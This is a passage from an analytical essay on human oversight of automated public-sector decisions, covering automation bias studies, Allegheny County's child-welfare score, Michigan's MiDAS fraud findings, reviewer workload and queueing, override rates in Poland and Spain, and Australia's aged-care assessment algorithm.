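Automation bias also requires contrary evidence for the reviewer to overlook. HMRC's temporary staff had almost none once the payroll check was gone, so more vigilant staff following the same procedure would have made most of the same mistakes.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist a biased system. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. They then used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while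 the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much money that applicant had returned. The researchers told those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

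Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model's advice. They often overruled the model, but no more often when it was discriminatory than when it was fair.

The biased advice still had an effect. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with advice from a fair model, while advice from generic models led to discrimination against women and Italians. Advice that people follow only a little can shift the outcome for a whole group if it always pushes in the same direction.

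Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low uptake to algorithm aversion. Choosing a stranger to do sums for a few euros is very different from hiring a colleague, and the participants never learned whether their choices had been good. But the participants hire or lend for a living, and an explicit warning about the model did not change how they treated it.

Reviewers may also accept advice when it fits what they already believe about a group, a pattern that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In the first of three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The next experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background.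 Participants were more inclined to follow a negative prediction when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither pattern. They ran this experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between officials and the general public. People who defer equally to algorithms and experts may also still defer too much or too little to both.

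In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, online workers read about criminal defendants and estimated their risk, some of them with an algorithm's risk score in view. Seeing the score improved their estimates, but copying it would have improved them more. The workers could not reliably tell when the score was accurate. They also responded to it differently by race, raising their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones.

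Judges, who have far more practice, show similar patterns. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely, and the racial gap in detention grew after the scores came into use. In Maryland, where human mistakes had made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

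*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which judges at bail hearings received a risk assessment for some arrestees and not for others. The assessment used six-level scales to rate the risk that a person would miss court or commit a new crime. Its recommendations did not improve the accuracy of judges' decisions about cash bail. Accuracy is hard to measure here, partly because some people pay the bail and go free anyway. But the result fits the Kentucky evidence that a score's effect depends on when judges choose to ignore it.

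### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can resist a machine's mistakes comes from a fault in Allegheny County's child-neglect model. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, a call screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Starting in August 2016, screeners also saw a score between 1 and 20, which the model calculated from the family's records. If the model predicted that a child was especially likely to be removed from home, the case got a "mandatory" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

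The county later discovered that its database had been sending the model zeros in place of real entries about some families. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. No ethics board would let researchers introduce such errors deliberately. Because the county disclosed the mistake, De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and compare them with those the screeners had seen. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports received between 2015 and 2017.

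Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those the fault had scored too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The home visits supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case or provided services after more than half of the investigations in the underscored group but only 15 per cent in the rest. When the model should have applied the mandatory label, screeners investigated at roughly the same rate even if the fault had cut the displayed score by more than 12 points.

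They did less well when the score was too high. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all cases with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those given it by mistake. Some of the decisions not to investigate were probably sound, since the score measured only one kind of risk and a screener might know, for instance, that a colleague had just investigated the family. Even so, a gap of nine percentage points suggests only a modest ability to tell wrong labels from right ones. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a screener who disagreed with it was not necessarily mistaken.

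The screeners had several advantages that many operators lack. They heard the caller's account, which the model did not use. They could open the family's records themselves, which still held the correct history where the model had received zeros, and they had time to look. Many had also learned the job before the county introduced the score, so they knew how to reach a decision without it. By contrast, a housing official who sees only "undeclared earnings" beside Dunn's name has no other source to show that the entry is wrong.

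All this helped the screeners correct individual cases, but it apparently did not lead them to the fault, because the tool displayed no input values and they could not see that a number had become zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing those values might have exposed the problem. A screener who overrides a strange score without reporting it protects one child but does not fix the database query.

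### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

The American state of Michigan offers a rare comparison between fraud accusations made by software alone and those in which staff took part. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties, which by law could reach 400 per cent. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

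People often quote a higher error rate, 93 per cent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported this rate from a review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The Associated Press (2017) clarified that it applied to about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided by itself. The 85 per cent comes from the completed review and covers many more cases.

In most reversals, the agency said, claimants had received benefits they should not have had but had not meant to cheat. The computer could correctly detect an overpayment but wrongly classify it as fraud, which could expose the claimant to a penalty several times the debt.

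The error rate was about half as high in the cases investigators handled, but their work may not explain the difference. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, and those it referred may have contained stronger evidence from the start. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had already cleared. If 85 per cent of the accusations in both groups had been wrong at the outset, and investigators had upheld every correct one, they would have needed to clear about 86 per cent of the wrong ones to produce a 44 per cent reversal rate. If the referred cases had been stronger to begin with, the investigators might have cleared hardly anyone. The published figures are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

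The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers an earlier stage of the review, which included 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, and in 72 per cent of those the accusation had relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns 7,800 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits. Averaging spreads his wages over the quarter at 600 dollars a week, so he appears to have been working in every week for which he claimed. Australia's Robodebt made the same mistake, but in these Michigan cases it happened even though staff took part in the decisions.

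Averaging was the agency's own practice until the federal Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who applied it carefully would have confirmed the computer's finding, and so would a second investigator. Some of the claimants who were cleared may have worked while claiming, because the agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something that the computer never had.

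Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a later law required a person to verify each one. The requirement is sensible, given the 85 per cent. But the 44 per cent arose in cases that already involved staff, so the effect of the requirement depends heavily on what the person checks. Asking the employer which weeks the claimant worked would catch the old mistakes, most of which would be missed by checking that the averaged wage exceeds the limit.

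### Explanations, training and deciding first

A common proposal is to have the system explain its results. The system in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did so with plus and minus signs that showed the professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. In the generic models, gender was one of those characteristics, so the professionals could see the bias on the screen, but it still influenced their choices. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an older study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was right.

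An explanation can also describe a calculation accurately and still hide a mistake. If Dunn's caseworker asks why the supplement fell to 60 dollars, the software can show that her income was 520 dollars, that the limit is 400 and that it subtracted a quarter of the difference. The arithmetic is correct, but the income figure is wrong. Listing the source and date of each figure would help the caseworker check any doubtful ones. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that a neat summary might discourage staff from opening the original records.

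The evidence on training is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found that the benefits of training reviewers, or of showing them how confident the system is, appear inconsistent across studies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public and had a better-calibrated view of AI. The study attributes this to training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, but future officers differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. It also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion.

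Signal detection theory suggests that a course warning officials about automation bias may only make them object more readily. In the example with a 3 per cent error rate, that would move the reviewer from 297 errors towards 605 in the table. Training is more promising if it teaches people to find and read independent evidence, as HMRC's experienced staff did when they looked for signs of work in payroll records. The Allegheny screeners had that skill from years of working without a score. New screeners will lack it unless the county teaches them to decide from the records alone.

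Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their results and possible biases. This seems right, because a caseworker who never learns which of her overrides were mistaken has no basis for changing when she overrides. An agency would also have to follow up some of the cases where she accepted the system's result, since those include the errors she missed.

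Another remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's result, so that it cannot sway their first judgement. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested versions of this with people who predicted how defendants would behave before trial. In one version, participants always saw the algorithm's score after making a prediction and could then change their minds. In another, they saw the score only when the algorithm estimated that it would be more accurate than their own prediction. The second version led to better decisions. A benefits agency could use that version only if it had enough reliable past decisions to learn where its staff tend to go wrong.

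A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer still has to choose between the two when they differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses this choice with signal detection theory. If the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the person does best with no leaning for or against the advice. If the AI is more accurate, the person does better by leaning towards accepting it, but the same leaning can do harm if the person is more accurate. Few caseworkers know how their accuracy compares with the AI's.

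The paper compares this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, because people are not good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect.

The arrangement can make more errors than the software makes alone. If the software is wrong in 300 of 10,000 cases, each decision has only two possible answers, and everyone's mistakes are independent, the arrangement makes about 154 errors when each official working alone is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and about 496 when each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. It makes fewer errors than the software only if officials are wrong less than about 15 per cent of the time. The agency also has to pay for a full human decision in every case, and for a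 second one wherever the first official and the software disagree.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Two caseworkers who can't see the software's answer will still reach the same one, that Dunn earns 520 dollars a week, if they rely on the same payroll file.

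## How many cases a reviewer can check

A caseworker could catch the mistake in Carol Dunn's payroll file only by looking outside it, by ringing her employer or asking for her payslips. Whether they do so depends partly on how many other cases are waiting.

Suppose the benefits agency has 50 reviewers who each work 35 hours a week, or 105,000 minutes in total. If the software flags 20,000 cases a week, they can spend an average of 5.25 minutes on each. If a proper check, including contacting the claimant and consulting outside records, takes 40 minutes, the reviewers can properly check only 2,625 cases a week, or 13 per cent. Checking every flagged case properly would take 381 reviewers.

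Few agencies would hire the other 331. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) note in *Rethinking the Loop* that benefits agencies often turn to such software for efficiency, in some cases to process millions of claims. They argue that these agencies must set aside people, time and money for oversight on a matching scale. The cost of that oversight reduces the savings that justified the software.

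With only 50 reviewers, the agency can check a few cases fully or all 20,000 quickly. If a full check catches 90 per cent of wrongful flags, fully checking a random 13 per cent of cases finds about 12 per cent of all wrongful flags. A five-minute check of every case would do better if it caught more than 12 per cent, which should be easy when the faults show on the screen, such as a birth date in the future. But if only a payslip can reveal the fault, the quick checks will miss it.

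Reviewers who are short of time may not choose well which cases to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Other approaches were to concentrate on borderline marks, to look for the AI's weaknesses, or to pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The workshops were meant to produce design ideas and did not establish which approach caught the most errors. Still, if an agency leaves the choice to its reviewers, they may spend their time on the easy cases.

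### Why managers shorten the checks

If 20,000 flags arrive each week and reviewers complete 2,625 proper checks, the backlog grows by 17,375 cases a week. Delays can become serious even when staff have enough time on average. The simplest formula in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival:

average time in the system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

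Service time is the length of a check, and utilisation is the share of working time when the reviewer is busy. Time in the system includes both the wait and the check.

| How busy the reviewer is | Time in the system, as a multiple of the service time | With a 40-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 80 per cent | 5 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
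| 95 per cent | 20 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 66 hours 40 minutes |

These are working hours, so the delay in the last row is almost two weeks. Delays rise so steeply because cases arrive irregularly. A reviewer can't use a free hour on Monday to check the six cases that arrive together on Thursday. Going from 80 to 95 per cent busy cuts the time a reviewer has to catch up from a fifth of the week to a twentieth.

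The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that the length of a check varies a good deal and that each reviewer has a separate caseload. If all 50 reviewers instead drew from one queue and were 95 per cent busy, a case would wait only about ten minutes on average, because someone would nearly always be about to finish. But an agency can't share every case if some need a specialist or a caseworker who knows the family, and sharing doesn't help if the total workload exceeds the reviewers' combined time.

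A manager with a growing queue can hire people, which takes months, or have the software changed to flag fewer cases, which may take longer. Shortening the check works at once. A reviewer who gets 50 cases a week and spends 40 minutes on each is just over 95 per cent busy, and a case takes 840 minutes on average, including the wait. If the manager cuts the check by a quarter, to 30 minutes, the reviewer is 71 per cent busy and the average falls by seven-eighths, to 105 minutes. The manager can see this improvement in the next weekly report, but the errors that the shorter checks miss may not come to light until someone complains.

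Targets can push staff the same way. According to the EDPS, internal policies and performance targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. HMRC was short of experienced staff and began its Child Benefit rollout without the payroll check that had protected people in the pilot.

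### Monotony, rare faults and false alarms

Reviewers who have enough time can still miss things because their attention fades. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge added that requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

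Mackworth's figures apply most directly to a human on the loop, such as a team leader watching the daily count of suspensions for anything unusual. A caseworker reads a new file every few minutes and decides each one, so her attention probably fades more slowly than Mackworth measured.

The rarity of errors is a bigger problem for caseworkers. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Signal detection theory suggests why. When errors are rare, reviewers who object only on strong evidence make fewer mistakes overall, as in the earlier example with a 3 per cent error rate, but they also catch fewer of the errors. Reviewers therefore tend to get worse at finding errors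 as a system makes fewer of them.

Reviewers learn the opposite lesson when false alarms are frequent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants are cheating, and the software flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 10 per cent of the honest claimants, producing 180 correct flags and 980 wrongful ones. A caseworker who clears every flag without opening the file will be right 84 per cent of the time, and after a few weeks she may well be tempted to do so. Bainbridge made a similar point about control rooms, where too many flashing red lights confuse the operator. Whether most flags are right or wrong, people learn the usual answer and start giving it automatically. The public loses money to fraud if that answer is to clear the flag, and claimants lose money they are entitled to if it is to confirm it.

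Airports use a partial remedy called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS suggests using the technique to keep people who oversee automated decisions alert. A benefits agency could add invented claims with known faults to the queue. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures because operators would stop trusting the computer. Immediate feedback probably reduces this risk, since reviewers learn which faults were planted. If one case in 20 were invented, the 50 reviewers would complete about 131 fewer real checks a week.

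The EDPS also discusses having a second person review each decision, which takes far more staff time. If both reviewers did a full 40-minute check, the agency would cover 1,312 cases a week, less than 7 per cent of the flags.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation leaves operators with harder tasks than their old job and less practice for them. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, often because they consider the operator unreliable. The operator keeps the tasks designers did not know how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Someone who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong, but may not have run the process by hand for months.

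Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Many of Allegheny County's call screeners resemble those former manual operators because they learned the job before the county introduced its score.

A chemical plant operator may have seconds to act and needs to know what the process has been doing, which is why manual operators used to come in up to half an hour before their shift. In a benefits office, Dunn's file will be the same tomorrow, and a caseworker with enough time can read it from the beginning. So the argument about losing skill applies to casework better than the argument about sudden emergencies.

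Automation can also mislead managers about how much work is left. An office might have 1,000 cases, of which 800 are easy and take 10 minutes each, while 200 are hard and take an hour each. The total is 20,000 minutes, or an average of 20 minutes per case. If software takes over the easy cases, the manager might cut the staff by 80 per cent because 80 per cent of the cases are gone. The remaining staff would have 4,000 minutes for the 200 hard cases. That is still 20 minutes per case, so the workload seems unchanged, but each hard case needs an hour.

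As a remedy, Bainbridge proposed that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by training on a simulator if that was impractical. Caseworkers could similarly decide some ordinary claims without seeing the software's answer. Managers may find it hard to justify using scarce time on claims that the software can handle, but Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

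### How often officials depart from the result

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help they could apply for. About 30 per cent of people fell into the third group, for which job centres had little to offer in practice. The software was supposed to be advisory, and clerks could refuse its results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jedrzej Niklas, reports early statistics in which they did so in just under one case in 100. Clerks refused so few results mainly because they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

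Police officers in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An officer asks the woman questions, and the software turns the answers into a risk score that affects how much protection she gets. Officers could raise the score by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the automatic result 95 per cent of the time. An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. The figure predates a major overhaul of the system that Spain announced in January 2025, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported.

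Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Professionals make the final decision about parole, and they seem to agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. That rate of agreement does not cover prisoners who have no current assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because either staff had not yet done one or it had expired after six months.

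Martínez Cristóbal, who studied both Spanish systems, argues that the systems have led professionals to disregard their own judgement because of automation bias. A low override rate can't prove this, though it may be right. Suppose two offices each override 100 of 10,000 results, a rate of 1 per cent. In the first, the software is wrong 100 times, and the reviewers correct 90 of the errors but wrongly overturn 10 correct results, so 20 errors remain. In the second, the software is wrong 2,000 times and the reviewers correct 100 of the errors, so 1,900 remain.

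To tell them apart, someone would have to recheck some of the results that reviewers accepted. The agency's existing records also contain a clue that takes less work to check. If reviewers override fewer results in busy weeks than in quiet ones, even though the cases are similar, they are probably accepting results because they lack time.

Other evidence from Poland suggests that clerks were not simply satisfied with the software. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to investigate why staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. Part of the reason is that they worked around it without openly correcting it. They could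 do this because they had to match people's spoken answers to a fixed list of options, such as the 22 for the question about the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who chose a different option could change the profile without recording an override, so the official count of overrides probably understates how often staff disagreed.

Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025), a later study of the same software in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, argues that research on oversight has focused on individuals' mental habits and neglected the settings they work in. It identifies four kinds of influence on frontline staff: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Other accounts of the Polish job centres suggest what these influences can look like in practice. The labour ministry called the tool advisory but also wanted more standardised decisions. The EDPS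 describes excessive workloads, too little training, unclear guidance on when to override, and results that advisers found hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

The study covers one tool in one country, and its four categories don't show how much each influence matters. But they do suggest that oversight depends on more than the number of reviewers and the minutes they have. If the Polish government had doubled the number of clerks, each would have had less work, but they would still have feared their supervisors.

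### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Agencies can't check every case, so a common proposal is to let software decide the cases where its confidence score is high and refer only the doubtful ones to people. Many machine-learning models produce a probability with each answer, which can be used as this score.

In the example with 20,000 flags and 50 reviewers, suppose 1,000 of the flags are wrong. If the reviewers pick 2,625 cases at random, about 131 will be wrongful flags, and a full check that catches 90 per cent of them will find 118. If the software instead refers the 2,625 cases with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 600 wrongful flags, the reviewers will find 540 in the same number of hours, more than four times as many. About 23 per cent of the cases they check will then be wrong, instead of 5 per cent, so they have more reason to stay alert and there is less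 risk that review will add more errors than it removes.

The other 400 wrongful flags are among the 17,375 cases that nobody opens. A model's confidence usually reflects how clearly a case resembles those it learned from, not whether the facts in the file are true. A claimant's file can look ordinary even when its payroll data is corrupted. The formula that sets Dunn's supplement has no measure of confidence, so when it calculates 60 dollars from a wrong income instead of 75 from the right one, nothing in the result shows the error.

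The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess their own limits. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue unless its designers have included an explicit way to hand the case over. One of its examples is a symptom checker that Babylon Health made for a British general practice service. In 2018 the health regulator raised concerns that the checker had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. A patient wrongly reassured by such a tool has no obvious reason to ask for a doctor.

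Agencies can also refer cases on other grounds. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an operator when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. That rule would have sent Dunn's case to a person, because she declared 460 dollars and the tax office had a record of 520. But data matching may produce thousands of such conflicts a week, and if it produces 20,000, reviewers again have 5.25 minutes per case. The agency could review the most harmful decisions first, such as stopping a payment, but Dunn's loss of 15 dollars a week would then be near the end of the queue.

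To find errors among the software's high-confidence decisions, the agency has to check some of those decisions too, preferably chosen at random. Otherwise its records will contain human judgements only on the doubtful cases, and the agency cannot tell whether 400 or 4,000 wrongful flags got through.

Referral also gives managers a less visible way to deal with a staff shortage. If half the reviewers leave, managers can change the threshold so that the software refers 1,312 cases a week instead of 2,625. No backlog appears and each check still takes 40 minutes, but the software alone now decides 1,313 cases a week that a reviewer would have opened.

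## When staff can see an error but cannot correct it

Suppose Carol Dunn's caseworker finds time to ring Dunn's employer and gets a payslip showing 460 dollars a week. The caseworker now knows that the official figure of 520 is wrong. Whether Dunn gets back the 15 dollars a week she is losing depends on what the caseworker has the power to change.

### Barriers to an override

The simplest obstacle is a screen with nowhere to enter a different answer. An income field, for example, may be read-only because the figure belongs to the tax office, so the caseworker can leave a note on the file but can't change the payment. Sometimes programmers leave out a choice that the law gives staff, as in the Australian software described in iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

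A legal rule can also make the software's answer binding. If the law lists the criteria for each level of payment and the software applies them, an official has no power to decide on any other grounds. An override button would not help, because an official who used it would be acting unlawfully.

Other obstacles discourage staff from correcting errors even when they have the power to do so. Suppose Dunn's caseworker can approve a result with one click but has to spend 15 minutes justifying an override in writing. If her target is 12 cases in a seven-hour day, four overrides take an hour, enough time for nearly two cases. If her manager also ranks staff by how often they disagree with the software, she has another reason to click "approve".

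The agency needs reasons for overrides so that it can check them and look for patterns, but nobody asks the caseworker why she accepted the figure of 520 dollars. An agency could even out the burden by letting staff pick from a short list of reasons and by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

An appeal may not help Dunn either. If the appeals officer can only press "recalculate", the software will fetch 520 dollars from the tax office again and produce the same 60-dollar supplement. The officer needs the power to change that input. In other cases every input is right but the rule gives an unreasonable answer, and the officer can correct the result only with the power to depart from the rule.

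### A hundred overrides and one faulty rule

Even when an override works, it corrects only one case. Suppose the payroll program that counts Dunn's holiday pay twice serves many employers, and 2,000 claimants across 20 benefits offices each lose 15 dollars a week. Caseworkers in one office find all 100 of their affected claimants and restore the right amount. The other 1,900 claimants still lose a total of 28,500 dollars a week.

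The overrides in that office can make the fault harder to find. Its claimants stop complaining, and an auditor who compares its final payments with payslips will find them correct. A head office that judges the software by final payments will count the 100 payments that staff corrected as the software's own correct results. If the overrides had been spread evenly over the 20 offices, each would have had only five, too few to look like a pattern.

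To use overrides as evidence, the agency has to keep the software's original result next to the final one, along with the reason for the change and the source of the disputed figure. Someone then has to sort the overrides by payroll program, which would show that all 100 came from the same one. The rule-level correction would be to stop relying on that program's figures until its maker repairs it. The agency would also have to recalculate the other 1,900 payments, because a repair that applies only to future claims would not correct payments already made.

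Agencies have good reason not to let a caseworker change a rule alone, because a mistaken rule change can harm everyone the rule covers, rather than the one claimant affected by a mistaken override. If the agency threw out the whole payroll file, for example, it would also lose accurate figures about people who really had concealed their wages. Rule changes therefore need testing, which takes time, so claimants need their individual cases corrected in the meantime.

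### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia's home-care system for older people shows what happens when staff lose the power to correct errors. On 1 November 2025 the government launched Support at Home, which subsidises services such as nursing and cleaning so that people can stay out of residential care. It has eight funding levels, from about 10,700 to 78,100 Australian dollars a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, a one-level error can change a person's funding by 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

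Under the previous system, specialist assessors used their clinical judgement to approve a package of care, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. An assessor still interviews the older person, for up to three hours if their needs are complex, although about 24 per cent of assessments are done by telephone. The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which contains 11 clinically validated tests and questionnaires. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue. Priority matters because more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story.

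The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, but it is much harder to follow than Dunn's income formula. According to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law, the algorithm considers what a person can do, how well their existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex. An official noted in October 2025 that the legal rules set out the first two of these but omit the regression equations, the formulas that give each compounding factor a weight. An assessor with only the published rules could not have redone the calculation.

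Assessors can also type notes about anything the questions miss. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on a Senate hearing in April 2026, explains that the algorithm does not use these notes. They help the assessor write a support plan, but only after the algorithm has set the budget for it.

Just before the launch, the department told assessment organisations that staff could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. In its talking points, the department said this was because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level and does not let staff assign a different level. The system would prompt assessors who used the override for a reason. The department also planned to monitor overrides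 and raise any improper use with the organisations through contract management, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

According to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, many assessors had heard that they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, but the government removed that ability without public consultation. Officials told the Senate hearing that the government had made the decision in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget.

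At the same hearing, Senator David Pocock asked about the purpose of the assessment delegate, the official who formally approves the classification. Julia Atkinson of the department replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the decision staff make is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. The delegate therefore approves the classification but checks only the information entered into the tool.

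Some of the evidence behind the algorithm dates from when a person was still expected to make the final decision. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department and mainly considered whether the data was fit for building a system to "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly" in 2024–25. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

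The department nevertheless relied on the trial in the answer it prepared for staff who asked how anyone could know, without their clinical judgement, that the algorithm was right. It first pointed out that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments. A large sample can help developers weigh common problems sensibly, but it is less helpful for rare ones. The depression scale and the two incontinence scales were each completed by fewer than 3 per cent of the people in the trial (about 660 at most), probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them.

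### What a review can change

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department for a review. If staff find an error in the assessment, the delegate has 42 days to request a correction. These routes can work well when an assessor has recorded something wrongly, such as a person's ability to climb stairs. If the answers are accurate but the result is inappropriate, a reviewer who must apply the same binding criteria should reach the same classification.

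At the April hearing, the department said it had received about 800 requests for review since November. It had completed 181 of these and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent. The algorithm was not necessarily right in the other 87 per cent, because a reviewer may uphold a decision that follows the rules but still gives someone too little care. The people who ask for a review are also not a random sample.

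By June, requests had reached 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). That is roughly nine times as many per month, but still fewer than one in 100 assessments if assessors kept up the previous year's pace of more than 200,000. The government has cited the low rate as evidence that the system works, while people in the sector reply that older people and their families find the review process difficult and unfamiliar. Both the rise and the low rate are hard to interpret without independently checking some cases in which nobody complained.

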